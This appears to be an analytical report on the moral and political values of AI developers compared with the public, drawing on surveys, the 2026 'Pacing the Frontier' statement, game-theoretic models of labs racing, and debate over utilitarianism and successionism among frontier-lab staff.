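# The moral outlook of AI developers, and how individual good intentions relate to collective outcomes

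## The question and the terms it needs

The moral outlook of AI developers means the values and moral judgements of the people who build artificial intelligence. Social scientists study it with questionnaires, interviews and observation at work. Philosophers and economists have been interested for much longer in the related problem of how people who each mean well can together produce a result that none of them wanted. The two subjects meet in AI because a few companies build the most capable systems, and many of their staff think those systems could do grave harm.

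In July 2026, 1,171 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They said that AI systems may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the United States government to support work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. Some of the signatories direct the work they are worried about, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei.

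Most of them also appear to mean well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) attributed his interest in AI to its promise for medicine. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer. He also listed loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks. Stated motives are weak evidence of real ones, particularly when the speaker sells the product. But even if they are sincere, it is unclear why people with decent aims would go on building something they fear, and whether their decency makes the result any safer.

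### Values, beliefs and outcomes

This puzzle contains three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is what developers value, such as whether they put loyalty above fairness or count a stranger's welfare as heavily as a relative's. The second is what they believe about AI's risks and benefits, such as how likely a disaster is or whether a rival would be less careful. The third is what their combined actions bring about, which depends on other people's choices as much as on their own.

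Two colleagues at Anthropic show how people with similar values and beliefs can act differently. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned, writing that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there, publicly agreed and put his own estimate above 10% within ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* He was still working at the company. Both think the risk is large, and nothing in their posts suggests that only one of them cares about human survival. They differed over whether Anthropic was acting responsibly. Coxon wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was doing so, while Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling systems far more capable than people. This disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Coxon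 said in an interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about what the pressure to race would lead to later.

So one person can leave and another stay without any moral disagreement. People who fear disaster can also be optimistic overall. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a 2023 survey in which 68% of published AI researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. A developer who holds both beliefs may think the work is worth the risk, while a colleague who has the same values but estimates the risk as higher may not.

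### Where writers locate the danger

Some critics think the trouble starts with unusual values. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that many people in AI companies lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, counted impartially. A utilitarian who thinks AI systems could be far happier than humans might risk human extinction for the sake of those systems. That would bring utilitarians close to successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI systems to replace humans. The commentary cites personal estimates, not survey results, from Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley. He estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with replacement because AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because it will be fitter to survive. The commentary also concedes that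 perhaps none of the individuals it names would endorse extinction, so its argument depends on what such people might do if they faced a hard trade-off.

Others blame organisations and markets that would lead ordinary people astray too. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash is likely to produce the worst outcomes. His argument does not require Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to be insincere. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public and, in Karpf's judgement, is winning the race whose dangers Amodei describes. By this reasoning, a kinder or more conventional person in the same post would have the same incentives to move fast.

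A different view holds that the values of individual developers matter a great deal because so few people build frontier systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of AI's builders and of the societies that govern them. He accepts that commercial competition can lower standards, but he also thinks a careful company can lead its rivals to raise theirs. For example, he asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Karpf starts from the same concentration of power but concludes that nobody should entrust so much to one chief executive.

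Some people think the danger is overstated. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), a report on Coxon, notes that sceptics have seen the companies' warnings as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. That explanation fits an executive better than it fits Coxon, who told an interviewer that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. But a sincere forecast can still be wrong, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability. If the sceptics are right that the technology is not very dangerous, that would be enough to explain why well-meaning people build it.

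These views can overlap, but a thought experiment separates the first two. In it, the frontier laboratories replace their staff overnight with equally skilled people who hold the public's mix of moral views. The danger should then fall sharply if unusual values are the problem, but hardly change if markets are. Nobody can run this experiment, so the argument depends on indirect evidence about how developers differ from other people and how much their values matter once they are at work.

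### Who counts as a developer

In this report, an AI developer is anyone whose paid work or research builds AI systems. This includes a doctoral student who trains a small model, an engineer who adds a chatbot to a bank's website, and a researcher at a frontier laboratory, meaning a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable general-purpose models. These three may have little else in common, and much of the research on "engineers" or "technology workers" is not specific to any of these groups.

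The largest surveys of AI researchers sample people who publish. AI Impacts, a research group that has run such surveys since 2016, carried out its fourth in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 in five leading conferences and one leading journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

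When few people respond to a survey, those who answered may differ from those who did not. Frontier laboratories present a more basic problem, because their researchers have been publishing less at these venues and many therefore never receive an invitation. According to the survey paper, the sample probably contains too few of them. More replies from the same invitation list would not fix this. Suppose 50 of the 1,580 respondents worked at frontier laboratories. If all 50 switched from yes to no on a question, the overall result would move by only about three percentage points. The published average could therefore be a good guide to academic opinion but almost no guide to the views of the people who train the largest models.

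The two groups are also likely to differ. People who consider the work unacceptable are less likely to apply to a frontier laboratory, and some who change their minds resign. Those who remain may own shares, and they have seen unreleased systems that outsiders have not. Petitions reach these people, but only those who agree with the text sign. *Pacing the Frontier* is good evidence that over a thousand employees hold the view it states, but it does not show what share of the workforce agrees. Its signatories also include strategists and heads of policy as well as people who train models.

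### How researchers measure moral values

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is the most common instrument in this field. It grew out of work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, who sort moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Political Ideologies and Moral Foundations of Engineering Professionals in the United States*, Kim and Jesiek (2023) gave it to 515 engineers across many industries, but few of them may have worked on AI.

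In half of its items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One consideration is "whether or not someone suffered emotionally", which counts towards care. In the other half, they rate how much they agree or disagree with moral statements, also from 0 to 5. Six items measure each foundation, so each score runs from 0 to 30. Two further items only check that respondents are paying attention.

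The scores are somewhat noisy. Researchers gauge their consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people's answers to the items on one foundation vary together. Kim and Jesiek obtained values from 0.59 for fairness to 0.76 for purity, which they considered acceptable though in places rather low. Scores with this consistency are good enough for comparing group averages but poor for classifying one person. In earlier American studies, liberals endorsed care and fairness well above the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five about equally. A gap between developers and the public may therefore also reflect the groups' politics rather than anything peculiar to people who build AI.

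Shalom Schwartz, another psychologist, developed a broader scheme of ten basic values. They include universalism (treating people equally and caring for the environment), security, conformity and tradition, as well as values few would call moral, such as power, meaning wealth and respect. Researchers commonly measure these values by describing a person who holds one and asking respondents how much they resemble that person. Because the scheme includes self-interested values, researchers can use it to see what people put first when they cannot have everything.

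Neither questionnaire can test the claim in *Suicidal Compassion*. A high care score shows that someone gives suffering great weight, but not whether they would count a machine's suffering or trade human survival for a larger sum of happiness elsewhere. To learn that, researchers must ask directly whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, or to let AI systems replace humans if the AIs would live happier lives. Such questions are more relevant to the claim, but the answers depend heavily on wording. In the AI Impacts survey, which asked for forecasts rather than moral views, two ways of asking when machines will be able to do all human work produced median dates 56 years apart, as Portfolio reported. All these methods record what people say about themselves, which can differ from what they do when a deadline is near.

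### The collective action problem

In a collective action problem, each party does what it judges best, but they all end up with a result that each considers worse than another they could have had. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Here the players are two laboratories, A and B, and each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to slow down or to race. Higher numbers are better for the laboratory concerned.

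| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI described this structure in a comment on the July statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. He said that by default each company and country has an interest in going as fast as it can, even if humanity would do better if the technology arrived more slowly.

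If the table stays the same but both laboratories care about their combined total, and they agree on the numbers, the dilemma disappears. Each then values the outcome at 6 if both slow, 4 if one slows and 2 if neither does, so slowing is better whatever the other does.

This does not depend on the particular numbers. When all players have the same goal and the same beliefs, they rank every combination of choices in the same order. Nobody can gain by departing alone from the top-ranked combination, because no other combination ranks higher. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player has a reason to abandon an arrangement that both prefer to the one they end up with. So if well-meaning developers bring about a result they all regret, either their goals differ in part, or their beliefs differ, or they have failed to coordinate. The exception is a mistake that everyone shares, such as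 underestimating the risk, which can ruin the outcome even when they cooperate perfectly.

Laboratories can still cooperate when their goals partly differ. Suppose each laboratory counts its own payoff in full and its rival's at some fraction *w*. If B slows, A values slowing at 3 + 3*w* and racing at 4. If B races, A values slowing at 4*w* and racing at 1 + *w*. Slowing is better in both cases once *w* is above one third, so moderate concern for the other side is enough. But if the reward for racing alone rises from 4 to 5, *w* must exceed two thirds before slowing is better in both cases. The same people, with the same goodwill, would cooperate in the first market but might not in the second. This is the strongest reason to take Karpf's emphasis on markets seriously without assuming that anyone in them is wicked.

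Developers who share the same goals can still do similar damage because of what they believe about each other. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". If two laboratories think this about each other, both will race for the sake of safety.

Poor coordination is harder to recognise. Suppose again that the laboratories share one goal, and that they value the outcome at 4 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 0 if only one slows down, because the pace hardly drops and the more cautious company loses its influence. Each laboratory should then do what it expects its rival to do, even if that means racing, since a mismatch is worth 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game. Both sides want the same thing, but they can still end up racing because they don't trust each other to slow down.

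Journalists tend to call the race a prisoner's dilemma, the more famous name, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Yet Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the company was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate. If he meant that OpenAI would slow once others did, he was describing an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company races even when it is certain that its rival will slow. An outsider who watches two companies race cannot tell which game they are in, and the remedies differ. In an assurance game, inspectors whom every company trusts could be enough to end the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies would break an agreement to slow even if they knew everything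 about each other, unless a law, a penalty or the prospect of future dealings made racing less attractive.

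## How developers' values and views on AI compare with the public's

Social scientists have compared developers' values and views on AI with those of other people, but seldom both in the same survey. Studies of values have mostly covered engineers or software staff in general, and much of the data predates the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Studies of views on AI are more recent and have mostly covered academics. Nobody has a complete list of AI developers from which to draw a random sample, so researchers email published authors, recruit on social media, or use the occupations that people report in national surveys.

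### Moral and political values

Of the 515 engineers who answered Kim and Jesiek's questionnaire in autumn 2020, 87 worked in computers, electronics or IT. Their regression predicts that a white man aged 30 to 49 in that sector, below middle management, would score about 20.5 out of 30 on care and 20.6 on fairness, but only 14.1 on loyalty, 13.5 on authority and 12.3 on purity. Earlier American studies found the same pattern among liberals. Engineers in manufacturing scored about 1.6 points higher on both loyalty and authority, with no detectable difference on care or fairness. Computing engineers therefore seem to mind about suffering as much as other engineers do, but to put less weight on group loyalty and hierarchy.

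Kim and Jesiek did not survey the public, so it is less clear how developers differ from it. The only comparison with the public in their paper dates from 1972, when 53% of engineers at two Massachusetts companies called themselves Republicans, compared with 30% in a national survey. By 2020, respondents in computing leaned liberal, averaging 3.40 on a scale from 1 (strongly liberal) to 7 (strongly conservative), while engineers in the car industry averaged 4.39. Most respondents came through social media, especially LinkedIn, and people interested in politics may have been more likely to answer.

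In *The high-tech elite?*, Be’ery and Epstein (2025) applied Schwartz's scheme of basic values to European Social Survey data from 2012 to 2020. They found that tech workers placed more weight than people in other jobs on openness to change, individualism and universalism, and less on conservatism. Developers were the distinctive group, while people who worked in tech without developing software had much the same values as professionals and managers elsewhere. Since universalism includes treating people equally, the findings give no sign that European developers care less than others about strangers. However, the survey covers software developers of every kind, and few of them can have been building advanced AI in those years.

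American tech workers are well to the left of most other employees. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech*, political scientist Niels Selling described a study he did with Pontus Strimling that compared eighteen sectors of the economy, including tech. Only employees in arts and entertainment were more liberal than tech workers, and no other sector was as anti-establishment, which Selling defined as disliking established authority, the mainstream media and the two-party system. He attributed the pattern to the profession rather than the firms, so a programmer at a bank may well share these views. Leaders of tech companies were also less conservative than leaders elsewhere, but the gap between them and their staff was still the fourth largest of the eighteen sectors, so tech executives' politics are a poor guide to their employees'.

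Some of this pattern may be specific to the United States. *Let that sink in*, a preprint on tech workers' politics, combines data from the European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. Tech workers outside the United States tended to share the cultural liberalism of their American counterparts, but not their economic views or their distrust of the establishment. Developers again held more extreme preferences than their non-developer colleagues or other professional elites.

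*Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) reviewed this literature alongside new data and concluded that AI developers' values and ideologies diverge significantly from the public's. It also called the existing research limited and often contradictory. The conclusion is easier to accept for politics than for morality in general. Someone who favours redistribution and distrusts authority is to the left of the average voter, but so are many millions of other people. A group can differ from the public on average even if nearly all its members hold views that are common among the public. Showing that developers are morally strange would require finding that many of them hold views hardly anyone else does, and these surveys did not look for such views.

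Founders of technology companies hold an unusual combination of opinions. In February 2017, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed 691 founders and chief executives for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), then excluded the 88 who were neither American citizens nor residents. They put the same questions to 1,636 members of the American public and 1,152 political donors. Of the founders, 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and the same share thought the government should make it easier to fire workers. Given four combinations of policy, 60% of founders chose taxing the wealthy for social programmes without regulating business tightly, compared with 36% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans in the public sample.

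The founders apparently had a general faith in markets that most people do not share, so self-interest does not fully explain their dislike of regulation. Broockman and colleagues asked half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to raise its fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among the founders, 93% approved of Uber's practice and 96% approved of the florists', though they had nothing to gain from higher flower prices. About six in ten members of the public, from either party, thought the florists were being unfair.

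The founders surveyed were also more cosmopolitan: 44% said that trade policy should put the well-being of people abroad ahead of Americans', the highest share of any group. This is closer to impartial concern for everyone than anything in the moral foundations data, though still far from utilitarianism. The survey is now old, and it excluded ordinary employees. Only 16% of the founders contacted replied, and founders of closed companies were harder to reach. The survey is still useful because founders set the terms on which developers work.

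### Optimism about the technology

The gap between developers and the public is clearer when the subject is AI itself. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team based at University College London, analysed replies from 4,260 AI researchers around the world. They took names from an online archive of research papers, ran the survey in June and July 2024, and compared the results with 2023 polls of the British public, including one by the Office for National Statistics. Among the researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public, while 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

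The 87% figure combines enthusiasts with people who think that good and bad roughly cancel out. The comparison is also between researchers worldwide and the public of one country, surveyed a year earlier. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference between the answers of researchers in the United Kingdom and those elsewhere, which removes one concern. Another concern is the response rate of 7.6%. The survey also covers mainly academics, since 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the remaining 23% included government staff as well as people in industry.

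Hope and fear about AI often go together, as they did in the AI Impacts survey. In a 2025 study summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 scientists who had published on AI and compared them with the public. They sorted people statistically by their pattern of answers about risks and benefits, which produced five groups.

| Attitude to AI | AI scientists | Public |
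|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

"Ambivalent" here means seeing both high risks and high benefits. Scientists were almost five times as likely as the public to be positive, but twice as many scientists were ambivalent as positive. A survey that asks only for the balance between benefits and risks doesn't distinguish an ambivalent scientist from one who expects little of either. Like the London team, Bao and colleagues contacted published authors, and about 8% replied.

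In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 members of its public panel and 1,013 AI experts in the United States. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports that the experts were significantly more optimistic than the public, particularly about medical care, education and the economy. This comparison covers one country and one year, unlike the British one. Despite their optimism, the experts shared the public's wish for more regulation. The technology founders in 2017 had a very different attitude to regulation, but they were answering about business in general, and people who publish research may not think like people who start companies.

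Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public in 2025. They recruited respondents through university mailing lists, industry contacts, Reddit and a website where users fill in each other's surveys. Among the public respondents, 83% judged AI's current effect on society to be negative, compared with 46% of the practitioners. The gap was somewhat smaller for AI's longer-term effect, which 77% of the public respondents and 51% of the practitioners judged to be negative.

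These figures are much gloomier than the London team's for both groups. The wording accounts for some of the difference, since asking about AI's current effect is different from asking about its overall risks and benefits. But Loakman and Lin's recruitment probably also attracted people with complaints. If it did so in both groups, the gap between them is more reliable than either percentage alone. That gap is 37 points for the present and 26 for the future, similar to the 30 points that O'Donovan and colleagues found using different questions, participants and recruitment methods. The optimism gap is therefore well established, but the share of developers who think AI is doing harm remains uncertain.

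A German study suggests what may lie behind the gap. In early 2023, Philipp Brauner of RWTH Aachen University and colleagues surveyed 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them from Germany and the Netherlands. Respondents rated scenarios drawn from a list of 71, ranging from AI tutors to the destruction of humanity, on their likelihood, risk, benefit and how good or bad they would be overall. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, reports that the experts saw lower risks and greater benefits on average. Benefits also affected the experts' overall ratings about three times as strongly as risks did, while risks affected the public's ratings much more than the experts'.

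People can agree about an AI application's risks and benefits and still disagree about whether to approve of it, because they weigh those risks and benefits differently. Suppose two people both score an application 1 for benefit and 2 for risk. One weighs benefit three times as heavily as risk, gets 3 − 2 = 1, and approves. The other weighs them equally, gets 1 − 2 = −1, and objects. More information about the application's risks and benefits would not necessarily resolve their disagreement. If developers and the public differ in this way, some of the optimism gap comes from values and not from developers' superior knowledge.

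The evidence is too weak to settle that. The expert group was small, and people rated the scenarios quickly. Petrova notes that both groups tended to see whatever they thought beneficial as less risky, which suggests that their general like or dislike of an idea influenced all their ratings. If so, the weights may partly reflect which rating best captured that general feeling. The study was also done shortly after ChatGPT's release, amid heavy news coverage, and German opinion may have changed since.

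### Harms, and what to do about them

Despite the gap in optimism, researchers and the public worry about many of the same things. When O'Donovan and colleagues offered respondents a list of possible negative effects, researchers and the British public most often chose the same three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction. Both groups of Brauner's German respondents considered criminal misuse a severe danger. In Loakman and Lin's survey, practitioners and the public identified similar areas of harm, though in different proportions.

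The London team took its list of harms from the public poll, and a fixed list makes agreement more likely because nobody can choose a harm that is not on it. The team also asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing about AI that worried them most. The 3,718 answers varied widely, with malicious use the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophic or irreversible disaster such as human extinction. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, which concerns whether AI systems follow human values.

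O'Donovan and colleagues see the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention the subject gets in policy and the media. They also criticise the AI Impacts survey for asking researchers to put a probability on human extinction, which they think conceals how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. But their own open question can miss concern about extinction. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about fraud, because fraud is already happening, and her answer would not show that concern. The 3.4% is therefore compatible with the AI Impacts survey, in which many researchers gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The British public were not asked the open question, so it cannot show whether researchers or the public worry more about extinction. In Brauner's study, the public feared a total loss of human control,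 while the experts thought it highly unlikely.

Surveys of what people want done about these harms give a more mixed picture. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 31% of practitioners but only 4% of the public thought companies should be able to train AI models on copyrighted work without explicit consent. Only about 24 practitioners held this view, and the usual margin of error is about ten points either way, but even the low end of that range is far above 4%. Most practitioners (64%) still opposed the practice, as did 90% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest a conflict of interest, because practitioners may gain professionally from faster research while other people fear for their jobs.

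On training data, however, researchers in the London survey held views close to the public's. Among academic researchers, 47% said AI companies should train only on text or images whose creators have explicitly permitted it, as did 43% of industry researchers. In a 2023 British poll, 37% of the public agreed, but a quarter answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Without the undecided, the figures are 49% for the public and about 48% for researchers.

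On this subject, the two surveys found similar views among developers but different views among the public. About one in four of the researchers surveyed by the London team would let companies train on anything publicly available, close to Loakman and Lin's 31%. Loakman and Lin found near-unanimous opposition among public volunteers, some of whom may have chosen a survey on AI because they disliked it, while the British pollsters found that the public was often undecided. The British question also had a middle option, in which creators could opt out, that people who disliked unrestricted training could choose instead.

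Two thirds of the researchers surveyed by the London team agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects in the world, which suggests they do not regard their work as morally neutral. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that researchers differed from the public over who should be responsible for safe use. The researchers wanted the public to have a say in how the technology is used but not in what to build, a view someone can hold while sincerely caring about the public's welfare. They were also less concerned than the public about whether AI systems can explain their decisions.

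Older surveys also found a mixture of agreement and disagreement. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) compared 524 machine-learning researchers, surveyed in September and October 2019, with 2,000 American adults surveyed in 2018. The researchers had published at the field's two leading conferences, and 17% of those contacted took part. Both groups put data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of self-driving vehicles among the five most important problems to manage. But the public considered the risks of competition between the United States and China more important than the researchers did, rating them 2.52 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.77. Americans also rated their armed forces among the most trustworthy organisations to shape AI, whereas researchers had little trust in the military of the country where they worked.

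Most of the researchers did not oppose every kind of military work. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Their low trust in armies fits the liberal, anti-authority values found in the other studies. Nationality may partly explain this distrust, because Zhang and colleagues compared researchers from many countries with a purely American public. The researchers may also have taken competition with China seriously but doubted that companies and governments could manage it. The survey is seven years old, and relations between AI companies and armed forces have changed a good deal since.

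Another American survey compared how the public and AI practitioners prioritise the principles that AI companies publish. For *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 743 people who matched the US census and 175 AI practitioners. After excluding those who failed attention checks, they analysed responses from 516 and 140 of them. When respondents chose the five most important of twelve values, 76% of the public included safety. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often.

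In a separate task, respondents judged how important values were for particular systems, such as one a bank uses to decide on loans. Practitioners rated most values, including privacy and safety, lower than the public did. They may have been more aware that maximising one value often means sacrificing another. If technical knowledge were the reason, people who knew more about machine learning would probably have given lower ratings in general, but Jakesch and colleagues found no such pattern. The study recruited nearly all the practitioners through a public appeal on Twitter and the rest from one large technology company, so they may not be typical even of American practitioners at the time.

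### Convergence or divergence?

O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers to think very differently from the public and were surprised by how much the two groups agreed about risk. Selling and Strimling emphasize the differences. Both can be right because they asked different people different questions. O'Donovan's team asked mainly academic researchers about AI, while the studies of values deal mostly with the politics of people who develop many kinds of software. A researcher can vote differently from her neighbours, distrust the army more than they do, and still agree with them that disinformation is a serious problem.

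How a team measures agreement also affects what it finds. If the public rated the seriousness of disinformation, data misuse and cybercrime at 9, 8 and 7 out of 10, and developers rated them at 6, 5 and 4, comparing rankings would show perfect agreement, while comparing averages would show a three-point gap on every item. The surveys of views on AI fit this pattern fairly well, since the two groups list similar harms but differ widely in overall optimism. The gap may matter more for policy than the order, because two groups that agree on which harm is worst can still disagree about whether it is bad enough to justify delaying a product.

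The results also depend on the comparison group. Non-developers in European tech companies share the values of professionals and managers, so they stand out from the general public if those groups do. Developers stand out from both the general public and other professionals and managers, which is the best evidence in these studies that something about the occupation, or the people who choose it, is distinctive.

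Like the AI Impacts survey, these studies are a poor guide to frontier laboratories, but the London one provides limited evidence about industry in general. Researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were slightly more likely to name jobs as their main worry (9% compared with 7%), and their views on training data differed little from those of academics. Any effect of working for a company on people's opinions was modest in this sample, at least on the questions the team asked.

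### Age, sex, education and income

The high proportion of men among AI researchers cannot be the main cause of the optimism gap between researchers and the public. In the London survey, 81% of researchers were men, compared with about half of the public. For this difference alone to produce a 30-point gap, the share of people saying that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks would have to be more than 90 points higher among men than among women, which is implausible. Most researchers also have advanced degrees, and this calculation does not rule out education as the main cause.

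Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the gap. Of the researchers, 93% had a graduate degree. If one in ten of the British public had one, a 36-point difference between people with and without such degrees would produce the whole gap. A difference that size would be very large but not absurd, and a smaller one could explain part of the gap. O’Donovan and colleagues compared researchers with the public as a whole, not with equally educated people, so their results don't show how much of the gap education explains.

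Jakesch and colleagues did make adjustments of this kind. In their model of how important people consider privacy, the baseline rating was 0.82. Women's ratings were 0.04 higher than men's, and 40% of the practitioners were women, compared with 52% of the public. The shortage of women therefore lowered the practitioners' average by 0.04 × 0.12, or about 0.005. The same calculation for Black respondents, who were 2.2% of the practitioners and 15% of the public, gives about 0.006. After the researchers adjusted for these and other characteristics, including age, education and politics, practitioners still rated privacy 0.08 lower than the public did, which is several times the two effects combined. Across the values in general, the researchers estimate that the shortage of women and Black respondents explains about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. Women were unusually well represented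 in their sample, but even if only 18% of the practitioners had been women, as in the London survey, the effect on the privacy rating would be small.

Politics explains more. Among practitioners, 52% called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and this accounts for about 27% of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness. When respondents had to choose between a fairer system and a more accurate one, practitioners leaned towards fairness more than the public did, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable once Jakesch and colleagues adjusted for politics and demographics. Adjusting for politics differs from adjusting for age, however, because people's politics partly express their values. Among the engineers Kim and Jesiek studied, for example, those in manufacturing were more conservative than those in computing even after adjustment for age, sex, race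 and seniority, but the difference disappeared when the model also included their moral foundations.

Among the same engineers, sector, seniority, age, sex and race together explained less than 9% of the variation in any moral foundation, so they are poor predictors of an individual engineer's moral profile. Women scored about two points higher than men on care and 1.8 points lower on loyalty, so a field with more women would have slightly different average scores. *Let that sink in* gives more weight to the industry's demographic make-up than the American studies do, but it deals with broader political attitudes, on which age and education may matter more.

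Income does not account for the founders' views either. Broockman and colleagues adjusted for education, sex, age and income, and the differences between founders and the public remained. Being rich does not seem to be enough to produce the founders' combination of views, since only 30% of millionaires in the public sample wanted both taxes on the wealthy and light regulation, half the share among founders.

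The same team also investigated whether these opinions come before the career. In March 2018 they surveyed students at Stanford, which produces more founders of technology companies than any other American university. Computer science students, like biology students, were more liberal than college-educated Democrats on most subjects. But the computer science students were less favourable to regulation than those Democrats, and the gap was wider than for the biology students. The computer science students had not yet made money from technology, though some no doubt expected to. This suggests that the field attracts people with a certain outlook as well as shaping those who join. If so, a laboratory that replaced its staff through ordinary recruitment would probably hire people with much the same outlook.

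## What people inside the frontier laboratories believe

If AI work attracts people with a distinctive outlook, the frontier laboratories may attract people whose outlook is even more distinctive. The AI Frontiers commentary on utilitarians in AI companies appeared in the week of Coxon's resignation. That week, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Many wanted to know why anyone would build such a technology. The commentary suggests the disturbing answer that some of the builders might not regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome.

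The commentary's argument concerns total utilitarianism, which adds up all happiness and subtracts all suffering. The argument works only if many influential staff hold this theory, the theory favours replacing humans with happier AI systems, and those staff are prepared to act on that conclusion.

### How common utilitarianism is

Most of the commentary's evidence about laboratory staff concerns their ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations, now works on strategy at Anthropic. He once shared a house with Dario Amodei and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. According to the commentary, effective altruists have tended to hire one another and now lead alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

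These ties make it more likely that these people have some sympathy for utilitarian ideas, but they don't show that anyone is a total utilitarian. A person can give a tenth of her income to malaria charities and still believe killing is wrong even when it would raise total happiness, or that she owes more to her children than to strangers. The commentary also counts people who merely find total utilitarianism the most convincing theory and may still have serious doubts about it.

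The only figures here come from Andrew Critch, who explained them in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, felt okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom, he wrote, had told him that humanity probably did not deserve to survive.

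His 2024 range covers every motive, yet the commentary's figures for just two motives, 10% and 5%, add up to 15% if nobody has both, which exceeds the top of that range. These figures are impressions. If he had spoken to 300 colleagues, 1% would be three people and 10% would be thirty. He was also describing AI developers in general rather than frontier-laboratory staff.

It is also doubtful that the 10% who supposedly think AI will be morally superior are utilitarians. They may mean that it will be wiser or kinder than people, rather than happier. Critch's examples of what leads people to successionism include short-sightedness, hatred of humanity, romantic attachment to an AI system, and the feeling that AI systems are humanity's children, none of which is an impartial concern for wellbeing. Critch shares some values with effective altruists, including philanthropy, and considers it disloyal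 to sacrifice humanity for a more advanced successor.

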